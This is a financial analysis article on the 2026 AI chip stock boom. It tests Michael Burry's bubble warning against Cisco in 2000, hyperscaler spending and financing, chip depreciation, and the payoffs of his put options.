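| | Cisco, March 2000 | Nvidia, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | $555 billion | $5.45 trillion |
| Revenue growth | 55% (year to July 2000) | 85% (latest quarter) |
| Price-to-sales | 29 | 23 |
| P/E on past profits | 201 | 43 |
| Net profit margin implied by the two ratios | 14% | 53% |

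The Nvidia multiples come from the Miami Herald, which also gives a forward P/E of 24. Barchart gives Cisco's P/E as 201, while *Strategist Defends Semiconductor Rally Despite Bubble Fears* (Phillips, 2026) says only that it was above 150. ETF Trends puts Nvidia at about 20 times sales and Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips, at 29, the same as Cisco.

Nvidia's stock was about a fifth as expensive as Cisco's had been in 2000 relative to profits, but nearly as expensive relative to sales, because Nvidia kept much more of its revenue as profit. If it had kept only 14%, as Cisco did, its P/E would have been about 164. Few companies of any size have kept more than half of their revenue as profit for long, because such margins attract competition. Nvidia's give its customers and rivals a strong reason to design their own chips.

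Burry predicted a smaller fall. The 15-point drop he forecast in Nvidia's gross margin would reduce its net margin to roughly 40% after tax and raise its P/E to about 57, still less than a third of Cisco's. His forecast that growth would almost stop matters more, because investors rarely pay even 24 times profits, let alone 57, for a company that isn't growing.

Cisco needed far more growth than Nvidia to justify its share price. For its P/E to fall from 201 to 20 at the same share price, Cisco's profits had to grow tenfold, which would have taken more than five years at 55% a year. Its sales grew 18% in the next fiscal year and then fell 15%. Nvidia's profits had to slightly more than double for its P/E to fall from 43 to 20. At the 62% annual growth that Bank of America says analysts expected, this would take less than two years.

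A lower starting valuation also makes an 80% fall harder to reach. After such a fall, Nvidia's shares would cost less than 5 times the profits analysts were forecasting in May. For the shares to fall that far while investors still paid 10 times profits, Nvidia would have to earn only about half of what analysts had forecast. That could happen in a severe downturn, but slower growth alone wouldn't be enough.

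The Cisco comparison is more convincing as a warning about how long a good company's shares can disappoint investors. Cisco's shares first regained their March 2000 peak on 10 December 2025, according to Real Investment Advice. By then, the company's yearly revenue had roughly tripled from $19 billion in 2000. Shareholders received dividends in the meantime, but they waited more than 25 years for the price to recover.

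### Real profits and peak profits

The usual reply to Burry is that the profits are real this time. Nvidia earned $120 billion in a year, according to The Next Web. Chip companies in the S&P 500 made 99% more profit in the first quarter than a year earlier, Butters reported. The strategist Denise Chisholm argued that Nvidia and Micron shares had risen as much as the companies' earnings, according to Phillips.

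That rebuts the claim that chip stocks rose on excitement alone, but it doesn't show that the shares were cheap, because chip companies' profits have often been highest just before they fell. In the first quarter, revenue rose 52% while profits rose 99%, so the average margin must have widened by nearly a third. If the extra margin came from a shortage, it would disappear when the shortage ended, even if customers kept buying as many chips.

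The S&P 500 as a whole gives a simple example. On 7 May the index closed at 7,337, or 21 times expected profits of about $349 a share. Its companies' net margin was 14.7%, the highest since FactSet's records began in 2009, against a five-year average of 12.3%. Assume that the profit forecast depends on the 14.7% margin, and that sales turn out as expected but the margin returns to 12.3%. Profits would then be $292 a share:

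| | Profit per share | P/E | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | $349 | 21.0 | 7,337 |
| Average margin, same price | $292 | 25.1 | 7,337 |
| Average margin, same P/E | $292 | 21.0 | about 6,140 |
| Average margin, ten-year average P/E | $292 | 18.9 | about 5,520 |

If profit margins had been average, the S&P 500's forward P/E in May 2026 would have been almost the same as at the index's peak in 2000. If both margins and the P/E returned to their averages, the index would fall by about a quarter. The comparison makes 2026 look a little too expensive relative to 2000, because margins in 2000 were also high for their time and a similar adjustment would raise that year's P/E too. Margins also don't have to return to an old average, particularly if companies with naturally higher margins have become a larger part of the economy.

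#### Micron's earlier cycles

Micron is the clearest case of a chip stock that looked cheapest near its peak. In late May 2018, during an earlier memory shortage, its shares cost about $62. The company earned $11.51 a share in the fiscal year that ended that August, which put the P/E at just over 5. By late December the shares had fallen below $30. Earnings fell to $5.51 a share in the next fiscal year and $2.37 in the one after, so buyers in May 2018 paid 26 times what Micron earned two years later.

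Something similar happened in 2022. Micron's shares peaked near $98 in January, at about 13 times that fiscal year's profit, and lost half their value by the end of September. In the next fiscal year, revenue halved and the company lost $5.8 billion. Its P/E was then meaningless because it had no profit. Yet investors who bought at around $65 in mid-2023 had made more than ten times their money by May 2026.

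In both downturns, a low P/E was a worse sign than a high P/E or none. In May 2026, Micron traded at 6.9 times its expected 2027 profit, but its share price of about $750 on 8 May was roughly 190 times its average yearly profit per share over the ten fiscal years to August 2025, without adjusting for inflation.

Neither multiple is a sensible guide by itself. The forecast depends on the shortage continuing, while the ten-year average includes years before AI companies needed Micron's most profitable memory. Over those ten years, Micron kept about 19% of its sales as profit. If the 2027 forecast were based on a 50% margin, a return to 19% on the same sales would raise the P/E from 6.9 to about 18. That is a typical P/E for an ordinary company, but Micron's could go higher because its sales fell along with its margin in past downturns.

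Investors can't use Micron's history to time a sale either. Its shares had a low forward P/E throughout the spring rally, and anyone who sold for that reason in March would have missed most of the gain. Micron's history is also weaker evidence about Nvidia, whose chips customers can't easily replace with a rival's. Nvidia is more at risk from a fall in orders than from the kind of price collapse that memory makers have suffered.

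Valuations came down after May, largely because profit forecasts kept rising. Chase's *Top Market Takeaways* (2026) described earnings and valuations moving in opposite directions in August, and in the autumn FactSet reported the S&P 500's lowest forward P/E in more than three years. By the end of October, according to Siblis Research's *NASDAQ 100 P/E ratio, CAPE and earnings growth* (2026), the Nasdaq-100 traded at 21.2 times expected profits but 32.8 times past profits, so investors were relying on profits to grow by 54% in the next twelve months. The index also still had a CAPE of 54.

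## Who was paying for the chips, and with what money

In spring 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were buying a large share of the world's AI chips and paying mostly with cash from their own businesses. By autumn, three of the four were spending more cash than they took in. They made up the difference with savings, loans and, in Alphabet's case, new shares. Burry's warnings about how companies would finance the boom have proved more accurate than his warning about chip orders, which were still growing in November.

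### Where a dollar goes

Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic or OpenAI $1 to use an AI model. The developer rents most of its computers, so a large part of that dollar goes to a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The cloud company has already bought the computers, and the rent repays it over several years. Most of their chips come from Nvidia, which had a gross margin of 74.9% in the quarter to April, according to its results. Nvidia therefore spends about 25 cents of each dollar it receives on making its products, through companies such as TSMC, SK Hynix and Micron, and keeps the other 75 cents for research, staff, taxes and profit.

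AI developers spend more than their customers pay them, because they train new models before anybody pays to use them, and investors supply the difference. Some of these investors also sell to the developers. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion. Amazon (2026) announced in its first-quarter results that OpenAI had committed to using about two gigawatts of Amazon's own AI chips.

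Cloud companies pay for computers upfront and collect rent on them for years, so a company whose purchases are growing quickly can run short of cash even if every purchase is profitable. The largest can cover the gap with income from advertising, software or shopping. Smaller ones, such as CoreWeave, borrow heavily, often using the chips as collateral.

Several companies can count the same dollar as revenue. If a developer earns $1 from a customer and pays 60 cents of it to Amazon, the two companies report $1.60 of AI revenue between them. In the spring, AI revenue was running at $37 billion a year at Microsoft, up 123%, and $15 billion a year at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Amazon.com, Inc. Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Some of that money came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which got part of their own money from investors.

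### What the four largest buyers planned to spend

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived things such as buildings and computers. The four largest hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud data centers, spent $410 billion on capex in 2025. A week before Burry's long drive, they planned to spend up to $725 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026). The table compares these plans with the cash their operations were producing. The January and October plans come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

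| Company | Capex plan, January | Early May | October | Yearly operating cash flow, spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $200bn | $220bn | $149bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $180–190bn | $195–205bn | $174bn |
| Microsoft | over $140bn (estimate) | $190bn | $170bn | about $187bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $125–145bn | $135–145bn | about $129bn |
| Total | over $640bn | $695–725bn | $720–740bn | about $639bn |

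The cash flows for Amazon and Alphabet (*2026 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2026) cover the twelve months to March. Those for Microsoft and Meta (2026) are first-quarter figures multiplied by four.

On these numbers, cash from operations would have covered about nine-tenths of the planned spending, leaving nothing for dividends, share buybacks or acquisitions. Microsoft and Meta could roughly afford their plans, but Amazon couldn't. It took on $53.4 billion of long-term debt in the first quarter, up from $0.7 billion a year earlier.

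Part of the increase went to higher prices rather than more computers. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion plan to more expensive components, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) names memory chips as the cause. The shortage that lifted Micron's profits therefore also inflated the capital spending totals that investors read as a sign of demand.

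#### The cash runs short

王 (2026) reported in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* that free cash flow in the third quarter was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet, −$2.1 billion at Meta and +$18.6 billion at Microsoft. Together the four spent about $26 billion more than their operations brought in. That was an eighth of their $210 billion of capex, so it was still fair to say the money came "mainly from cash flow", but a year earlier they had a large surplus. Their combined free cash flow over twelve months fell from $209 billion to $62 billion, by Fitzgerald's count.

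Alphabet's finances changed the most. It had never reported a quarter of negative free cash flow before the spring, according to Fortune (2026). In June it raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). In the third quarter it sold another $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of bonds (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Some of the shortfall was temporary, because Alphabet paid a European fine that quarter and built up an inventory of its own AI chips, called TPUs, for sale.

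By the autumn, Microsoft had still not sold bonds to pay for AI, although it leased some of its data centers, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*.

### Burry's case against the orders

Burry examined the buyers in the third part of "The Heretic's Guide to AI's Stars", which he published two days after Nvidia reported record results in May. He headed it with the line "They are just flying empty airplanes around," apparently meaning that the computers were running without paying customers. He was more interested in Nvidia's customers than in its unsold inventory, which didn't worry him. "Customer concentration is off the charts," he wrote.

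Hyperscalers bought $38 billion of Nvidia's data-center products that quarter, up 12% from the previous quarter, while sales to everyone else rose 31% to $37 billion, according to Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). But many of the other buyers are specialized AI cloud companies, which rent computers to the same few developers and to the hyperscalers themselves. CoreWeave, one of these companies, got 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. Nvidia's customer base was therefore broadening less than it appears from these figures. If two or three large companies cut their spending, Nvidia would also lose sales to the cloud companies that rent to them.

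#### Training and benchmarking

Training a model takes enormous computing power and earns nothing until people use the result, while running the finished model for customers brings in money each time. For this reason, Burry expected chip orders to fall once the phase of training and benchmarking passed.

Comments by Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, offer some support for this. Asked in April how he divided scarce computing power, he said the starting point was what the company needed to develop its leading models. A company that serves its own researchers first can fill its data centers and turn customers away even if customers are not the main users.

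There is also stronger evidence that paying customers wanted more computing power. Outside developers using Google's models through its programming interface processed 16 billion tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word) per minute in the first quarter, up from 10 billion in the previous quarter. Pichai said Google's cloud division would have earned more if it could have met demand, and Microsoft expected to be short of capacity until at least the end of the year. The companies don't disclose how much of their computing goes to training, so outsiders can't measure the part of demand that Burry distrusts. Training also has no set end, because each developer has to keep training new models for as long as its rivals do and investors will pay for it.

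In January, Burry expected Nvidia to sell about $400 billion of chips in 2026 and wrote "I do not see how that math works", according to Benzinga's *Michael Burry Bets Against Nvidia*.

#### The bullwhip

Even a mild slowdown in the growth of AI use could cause a sharp fall in chip orders. Suppose a cloud company has 100 computers, and 20 wear out each year. If customers need 20% more computing, the company buys 40 computers, 20 as replacements and 20 to grow. If growth slows to 5% the next year, it needs 20 replacements but only 6 more computers to grow, so it buys 26. Its orders fall by 35% even though use is still rising.

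The effect is worse for suppliers. If the chip maker expects orders to keep climbing and buys parts for 50 computers, but sells only 26, it has parts for 24 left over. If it sells another 26 the following year, it needs to buy parts for only 2.

Suppliers know this, so in a shortage they ask for firm commitments. Nvidia had $119 billion of supply commitments when Burry wrote. Its products were costing it about $20 billion a quarter, so this was nearly a year and a half's worth of supplies. Without these commitments, Nvidia might not have got the memory and manufacturing capacity it needed, but they move the risk of a slowdown from the suppliers to Nvidia. Cisco made similar commitments in 2000, and in 2001 it wrote off about $2.2 billion of parts it no longer expected to use.

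No slowdown had occurred by the autumn. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to October was $116 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, and its supply commitments had risen further, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*.

### Circular deals and hidden debts

Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer spends the money on renting computers, and the cloud company spends the rent on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and about $7.5 billion of gross profit. It also records its $10 billion stake in the developer as an asset, not a cost. If the developer later earns enough to pay its own rent, everyone benefits. If it fails, Nvidia loses the stake and has in effect paid for its own chips.

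Such deals can explain only a small part of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia promised to invest about $40 billion in OpenAI and Anthropic, or an eighth of its annual revenue at the spring rate, and the two companies will spend that money over several years.

The cloud companies' order books depend more heavily on a few developers. Microsoft had $627 billion of contracted future revenue in the spring, up 99% in a year. Excluding OpenAI, the increase was 26%. These growth rates imply that OpenAI accounted for at least $230 billion, more than a third of the total. OpenAI fell short of its revenue plans late in 2026, and it can pay such sums only if it keeps growing quickly or keeps finding investors.

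#### Off the balance sheet

A company can also use a data center without showing the debt behind it. Meta owns 20% of two large projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost a combined $41 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Other investors put up the remaining $33 billion or so, and Meta will pay rent once the buildings open in 2028 and 2029. Alphabet had agreed by July to backstop about $51 billion for other companies' data centers, Fortune reported, so it could have to pay if those companies don't.

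By the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that hadn't started. Together these were more than twice its yearly revenue, though many stretch beyond 2031 (Rijo 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Alphabet discloses these commitments in its filings, but they don't count as debt.

In June, Burry criticized a deal to supply 100,000 Nvidia chips to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The deal used a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold one set of assets. Such a vehicle typically raises money from investors and lenders, buys the chips, and rents them to the company that will use them. That company gets the chips without borrowing, and the lenders can seize them if it stops paying rent. According to *Michael Burry Says NVIDIA Is Putting your Pension At Risk* (Jander, 2026), an offshore insurance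 company took on much of the risk in the xAI deal. Burry objected that retirees might bear the losses, because insurers invest people's retirement savings.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees the same insurers as a source of safety. In *AI and Financial Stability*, Slok (2026) argues that pension funds and insurers can hold a loan through a downturn because their obligations are decades ahead, while a bank may have to sell when depositors want their money. Slok is right that this makes a panic less likely, but a patient lender can still lose money on a bad loan, and Apollo earns money by arranging such loans. The argument also works better for the buildings than for the chips. Slok compares a 20-year data center with a pension fund's 20-year horizon, but about two-thirds of Microsoft's spending in the spring went on shorter-lived equipment, mainly processors.

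#### The bezzle

Burry's third part also refers to "the bezzle", a word the economist John Kenneth Galbraith coined in *The Great Crash, 1929* (1955). It is the amount that embezzlers have stolen but their victims haven't yet missed. Until the victims find out, the thieves are richer and the victims feel no poorer, so people as a whole believe they have more money than they do. Galbraith thought the bezzle grew in good times, when people were trusting, and shrank in bad times, when they checked the accounts. The investor Charlie Munger later extended the idea to money that people waste legally without noticing.

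Munger's version fits the AI boom better because it doesn't require theft. Amazon's second-quarter net profit was $62.6 billion, and Amazon (2026) reported that other income, mostly from its stakes in Anthropic, added $53.4 billion before tax. That gain wasn't cash. It reflects the price investors put on Anthropic, and some of the money Anthropic raises comes back to Amazon as rent. There was a bezzle only if Anthropic's revenue fails to grow enough to justify that price, in which case Amazon's shareholders were never as rich as the accounts suggested. Alphabet recorded a paper loss of $8.7 billion on its own investments in the third quarter.

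### How long a chip lasts

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, instead of subtracting the full price from profit in the year of purchase. Accountants call this depreciation. If the company expects to use the chip for longer, it subtracts less each year and its profit is higher.

Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips that earn $5 billion a year after electricity and other running costs. If the company depreciates the chips over three years, depreciation is $3.33 billion a year and the yearly profit before tax is $1.67 billion. If it depreciates them over six years, depreciation is $1.67 billion a year and the profit is $3.33 billion. Shareholders who pay 25 times profits would value the business at about $42 billion under the three-year schedule and $83 billion under the six-year one.

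If the chips do last six years, the longer schedule is correct. But suppose that newer chips make them worthless after three years. The company then has to write off the $5 billion of cost it hasn't yet counted:

| Profit | Three-year schedule | Six-year schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $1.67bn | $3.33bn |
| Year 2 | $1.67bn | $3.33bn |
| Year 3 | $1.67bn | −$1.67bn |
| Total | $5bn | $5bn |

The total profit is the same, but on the six-year schedule investors see two very good years followed by a loss.

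The choice of schedule matters most when spending is growing. A company that buys $10 billion of chips every year eventually records $10 billion of depreciation a year on either schedule, from three batches at $3.33 billion each or six at $1.67 billion each. If its purchases double each year, from $10 billion to $20 billion to $40 billion, depreciation in the third year is $23 billion on the three-year schedule and under $12 billion on the six-year schedule.

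Burry argued in November 2025 that AI chips stay useful for only two or three years and that hyperscalers would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Alphabet depreciates its servers and networking equipment over six years, Meta depreciates most of its servers over five and a half, and Microsoft uses up to six. In 2025 Amazon cut the life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast. That change is consistent with Burry's reasoning, though five years is still longer than his estimate. *AI Bubble Is Ignoring Michael Burry’s Fears* (Bryant, 2025) also estimates a life of about five years, far shorter than that of the railroads or fiber-optic cables built in earlier booms.

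Nvidia replied in a memo to financial analysts that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that chips it launched in 2020 were still heavily used and profitable. *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter* reports the same defense. Burry answered that a chip can be in use without earning much, and compared old chips to the aging planes that airlines bring out for the holidays.

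Both can be right at different times. When computing is scarce, customers will rent old chips because they can't get new ones. When it is plentiful, customers will drop the old chips first, because they use more electricity for the same work. The usefulness of a four-year-old chip in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how much revenue a chip that age will generate in 2029, so Burry's argument about depreciation depends on his argument about demand.

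#### Whether the revenue is enough

This dispute affects estimates of annual depreciation by tens of billions of dollars. A rough calculation assumes that the hyperscalers spend $700 billion in 2026, with 65% going on equipment, as at Alphabet in the third quarter, and the rest on buildings that last 20 years. The year's purchases would then add about $88 billion a year to depreciation if the equipment lasts six years, or $164 billion if it lasts three.

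Their cloud businesses grew at a rate between those figures. In the third quarter, revenue rose 39% at AWS to $46 billion, 48% at Microsoft's Azure to $33 billion and 103% at Google Cloud to $31 billion, according to 王. Their combined revenue was about $39 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025, or $157 billion at an annual rate.

So one year's growth in cloud revenue would comfortably exceed the extra depreciation if chips last six years, and would fall slightly short if they last three. The comparison favors the companies by leaving out the cost of electricity, staff and interest. But it also understates their gains, because it omits what AI adds to advertising at Google and Meta, and most of the revenue that computers bought in 2026 will bring in later. Tom's Hardware reported that Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, argued that revenue growth justified the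 spending and told the Financial Times, "The AI economy is healthy."

Depreciation has no effect on free cash flow, which subtracts the whole payment when the company makes it. The fall in the hyperscalers' free cash flow is therefore more certain than any estimate of how much their profits are overstated, but it doesn't show whether the investments will be profitable.

### The comparison with 1999–2000

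The hyperscalers resemble the telecom companies of the late 1990s more than they resemble the internet startups. After Congress opened the US telephone market to competition in 1996, dozens of companies borrowed to lay fiber-optic cable. Many had little revenue, so equipment makers lent them money to buy equipment. By 2000, Lucent had committed about $8.1 billion to customer financing, nearly a quarter of its annual revenue, and its Canadian rival Nortel had committed about $3.1 billion.

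In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend as much as $2 billion to one of its customers, Winstar, which sold wireless broadband to offices. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused it more money, and Lucent lost the loans and the customer. Lucent's yearly revenue fell from about $38 billion in 1999 to about $12 billion in 2002, although part of that fall came from spinning off divisions.

Nvidia has mostly bought shares in its customers instead of lending to them. This is riskier for Nvidia, because lenders get paid first in a bankruptcy, but safer for the customers, which owe no interest on shares and can't default on them. That makes a chain of sudden bankruptcies less likely than in 2001, at least among the developers, though the smaller cloud companies do have large debts.

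More of the new capacity was also being used than in the dot-com bubble. By common estimates, less than 5% of the fiber in the United States was carrying traffic in 2002. Nobody has found idle AI data centers on that scale, and the hyperscalers were turning customers away.

#### Bonds and venture capital

AI's share of new financing looks much like that of technology in 2000. The figures for 2026 come from Slok and cover the year up to June:

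| Share of new money | Around 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | under 40% to internet companies, 80% to all technology, media and telecom (1999) | 87% to AI |
| High-yield bonds | 40–50% from technology, media and telecom (2000) | 38% from AI |
| Investment-grade bonds | 25–30% from technology, media and telecom (2000) | 49% from AI |

The popular comparison of 87% with 40% exaggerates the difference, because "internet companies" was a narrow group in 1999. Venture investment was only slightly more concentrated in AI in 2026 than it had been in the wider technology group in 1999. The 87% represents $220 billion of a $253 billion total, and OpenAI alone announced a $110 billion round in February. If Slok's total includes all of that round, AI's share without it was about 77%. Amazon and Nvidia had promised $80 billion of the $110 billion, so a good part of the year's "venture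 capital" was money from suppliers.

High-yield bonds, or junk bonds, come from companies with weak credit ratings. AI's share of these bonds was close to the telecom-era level, which casts doubt on the claim that only rich companies were borrowing for AI. But the amount was just $21 billion, less than two weeks' operating cash flow for the four hyperscalers. Most of the borrowing, $140 billion, was in investment-grade bonds.

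A good credit rating offers less protection than it seems to. More than $100 billion of the investment-grade bonds that companies sold in 1999 and 2000 had become junk by 2002. The hyperscalers are much stronger than the telecom companies were, and some credit analysts aren't worried. In City AM's *Big Tech’s AI borrowing boom tests US bond market*, John Lloyd of the fund manager Janus Henderson said that if AI failed "it will be bad for their equity", but that their debt would probably stay very solid. That is reassuring for bondholders, but Burry's warning was about shares.

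#### New shares

A large supply of new shares can end a bubble because investors need more money to buy them. In 1999, 476 companies went public in the United States and raised about $65 billion, by Jay Ritter's count. Their shares rose an average of 71% on the first day. Another 380 companies went public in 2000. Many early investors and employees became free to sell just as the market peaked.

Far fewer companies were going public in 2026 than during the dot-com bubble, but they were much larger, and established companies were selling shares too. Alphabet's share sale in June raised about two-thirds as much as all new US listings in 1999, after adjusting for inflation. A year earlier, Alphabet had been buying back its own shares. When a company that large switches from buying its shares to selling them, other investors have to make up for the lost demand.

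#### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from 4.75% in June 1999 to 6.5% in May 2000, as the dot-com bubble was ending. At the market's peak in March 2000, the rate was 5.75%, about 2.5 percentage points above inflation. The increases made borrowing more expensive just when the telecom companies needed to borrow again.

In 2026 the Fed was holding its rate steady at 3.5% to 3.75%, after a cut in December 2025, while inflation was 3.9%. Borrowing therefore cost much less than in 2000, which weakens Burry's comparison. But inflation that high would make it harder for the Fed to cut rates quickly if shares collapsed. After the dot-com bubble burst, the Fed quickly cut its rate, reaching 1.75% by the end of 2001, but the Nasdaq Composite kept falling until October 2002.

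Slok adds that the hyperscalers' own bond sales were pushing up interest rates on loans of two to seven years. Later in the summer, Slok estimated in *The AI Buildout Is Expanding the Role of Private IG* (2026) that AI companies could need more than $2 trillion of further investment-grade debt, and that the public bond market might absorb less than half of it by 2030. Apollo would gain from that, since it arranges private loans.

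### What regulators and rating agencies made of it

Officials grew more cautious as borrowing rose. In October 2025 the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said an AI bust was unlikely to cause a wider financial crisis because companies weren't paying for the boom with debt. AI investment had grown by less than 0.4% of US output since 2022, compared with 1.2% for the dot-com boom between 1995 and 2000. Gourinchas made that assessment before Amazon's and Alphabet's large bond sales of 2026.

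The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years and that about half of the money would come from outside the companies, mostly as debt. The Bank warned that lenders could suffer losses if AI shares fell sharply.

In January, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, estimated in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) that private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing a decade or so earlier. It also found that these borrowers paid about the same interest as other companies even though shareholders were betting on extraordinary growth, so either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits.

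The rating agency Moody's counted $662 billion of data-center leases that five large technology companies had signed but that hadn't yet started. Because they hadn't started, the leases didn't appear as debt on the companies' balance sheets. 王 reported that another agency, S&P Global, expected six large AI spenders, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and not to recover until about 2029.

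These institutions were mostly asking whether an AI bust would hurt banks, insurers and bondholders. Chip stocks could fall a long way without hurting any of them. Fitzgerald expected the four hyperscalers to spend about $1 trillion in 2027. If the companies held spending at its 2026 level to protect their cash flow, no lender would lose money, but chip makers and their suppliers would miss out on more than $100 billion of orders they were preparing to fill.

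## Burry's own bet, and why he told others not to copy it

When Burry published his warning, he had already bet on a large fall in chip stocks, mainly through put options that would expire early in 2027. His puts and short positions made up about 9% of his portfolio. He told readers not to copy these bets, but to sell stocks and hold cash instead.

### What he held

Malik reported that on 4 May Burry disclosed puts on SOXX, QQQ and Nvidia, and a short position in Palantir that he had opened at $147 a share. He already held Palantir puts, which Quartz (2026) had described in April. Jain (2026) reported in *Michael Burry Adds To NVDA, QQQ Puts, Warns AI Trade Resembles Dot-Com* that he bought more puts on 6 May.

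| Position | Strike or price | Expiry | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOXX puts | $330 | January 2027 | 24 April, 4 and 6 May |
| QQQ puts | $525 | March 2027 | 4 May |
| QQQ puts | $550 | January 2027 | 6 May |
| Nvidia puts | $125 | March 2027 | 4 and 6 May |
| Nvidia puts | $115 | January 2027 | 6 May |
| Palantir puts | $100 | December 2026 | April |
| Palantir puts | $50 | June 2027 | April |
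| Palantir short sale | $147 | none | 4 May |

Burry also held puts on the software company Oracle and a short position in Tesla. On 4 May his puts made up 6.9% of his portfolio, "a little above my normal maximum", and his direct short positions another 2.5%. If every put expired worthless, he would lose that 6.9%. But a put covers stock worth far more than the put costs, so Burry could also accurately call his short position large and leveraged.

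The press has confused these two amounts before, reporting in November 2025 headlines that he had bet $1.1 billion against Nvidia and Palantir. Rim explained in *Michael Burry, of “Big Short” fame, discloses options bets against Nvidia* that this was the value of the shares the puts covered, $912 million of it in Palantir. Burry said the Palantir puts had cost him $9.2 million.

Burry held the puts alongside shares in companies he considered depressed and cheap, as he had in 2000, according to Awesome Capital's *Michael Burry is not a believer* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. If the boom continued and lifted those shares too, their gains would help pay for the puts. A reader who bought only the puts would have had no such gains to offset the losses.

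#### His conflict of interest

Burry makes money if his readers sell chip stocks, because lower prices make his puts more valuable. He also sells subscriptions, and a frightening forecast can attract subscribers whether or not it comes true. He disclosed his positions, and neither interest makes his argument wrong, but readers have reason to check his evidence.

It is unclear whether Burry can move prices. The Nasdaq-100 fell 2% on 4 November 2025, just after his bets against Nvidia and Palantir became public. *Markets plunge worldwide after ‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry reveals $1.1 billion* (Edwards, 2025) linked the two. SOXX fell 2% on 27 April 2026, the first trading day after he disclosed his puts on the fund. Benzinga (2026) found no other news specific to chip companies that day, but a small drop is unsurprising after 18 straight gains. On 11 May, the first trading day after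 he advised readers to sell, SOXX rose 2.4%.

### How far SOXX had to fall

SOXX closed at $520.30 on 8 May, according to Twelve Data's *iShares Semiconductor ETF*. When a put with a strike of $330 expires, its value is:

value = $330 − price of the fund, or zero if the price is above $330

The fund therefore had to fall 36.6% by mid-January for the put to be worth anything at expiry. It had started 2026 at about $300, so a fall that large would erase nearly nine-tenths of its gain for the year.

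To profit at expiry, the buyer also has to recover the premium, the price paid for the put. This example uses a premium of $10 a share, which is not the price Burry paid. The standard Black–Scholes formula for pricing options gives about $10 for a purchase on 8 May, with an interest rate of 3.7% and volatility of 50%. Volatility measures how widely a price swings, as the standard deviation of its returns over a year.

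| SOXX at expiry | Change from 8 May | Value of the put | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $520 | 0% | $0 | −$10 |
| $416 | −20% | $0 | −$10 |
| $330 | −37% | $0 | −$10 |
| $320 | −38.5% | $10 | $0 |
| $260 | −50% | $70 | +$60 |

Some reports called the SOXX puts a bet on a 30% fall. That was roughly right in late April, when the strike was 27% below the fund's price. By 8 May the fund had climbed, and a buyer holding to expiry needed a fall of more than 38% to make money.

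An investor could correctly predict a crash and still lose the whole premium. If SOXX rose another 30% and then fell 40%, it would end at $406. That would count as a crash in the research by Greenwood and colleagues, but the put would expire worthless.

#### Before the expiry date

The buyer doesn't have to wait until January, because other investors will pay for a put that might still become valuable. Its price depends on how far the fund is from the strike, how much time is left and how volatile investors expect the fund to be. These estimates use the same formula and change only the conditions listed:

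| Change after 8 May | Estimated value of the put |
|---|---|
| None | $10 |
| Three months pass with the fund still at $520 | $5 |
| The fund rises to $616 by 3 June | $4 |
| Volatility rises from 50% to 60% | $18 |
| The fund falls 20% at once | $25 |
| The fund falls 20% at once and volatility rises to 60% | $35 |

A quick 20% fall would more than double the buyer's money, but the put would still expire worthless if the price fell no further. Burry could therefore profit from a drop much smaller than the one needed to reach the strike price, if it came soon and he sold the puts.

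SOXX did rise to $616, closing at $615.68 on 3 June. On these assumptions, someone who bought the put on 8 May would have lost almost two-thirds of the premium in less than four weeks. The jump in volatility is also plausible. *Week of 7/20/2026* (Xu, 2026), a market note for the exchange operator Cboe, reports that one-month options on SMH, the other large chip fund, implied volatility of 59% in July, a one-year high, though options with many months left usually react less.

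SOXX later split its shares three for one, so today's quotes look much lower, and the $330 strike is equivalent to $110 in today's shares. The March dividend was about 20.8 cents a share according to Twelve Data, and iShares now lists it as 6.9 cents.

### Why he advised against shorting

"Shorting is not the answer," Burry wrote on 10 May. "It is not something most people should ever do." He said that puts were expensive and that selling shares short could still cause "significant pain".

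#### The price of puts

Burry was right that puts on chip stocks were expensive. In mid-May, SMH options had an implied volatility of 47.3%, compared with the fund's actual volatility of 38.8% over the previous 20 trading days, according to Options Analysis Suite's *VanEck Semiconductor ETF (SMH) IV/HV History*. If SOXX's volatility were 38.8% until January, the put in the example would have been worth about $4 on 8 May, not $10.

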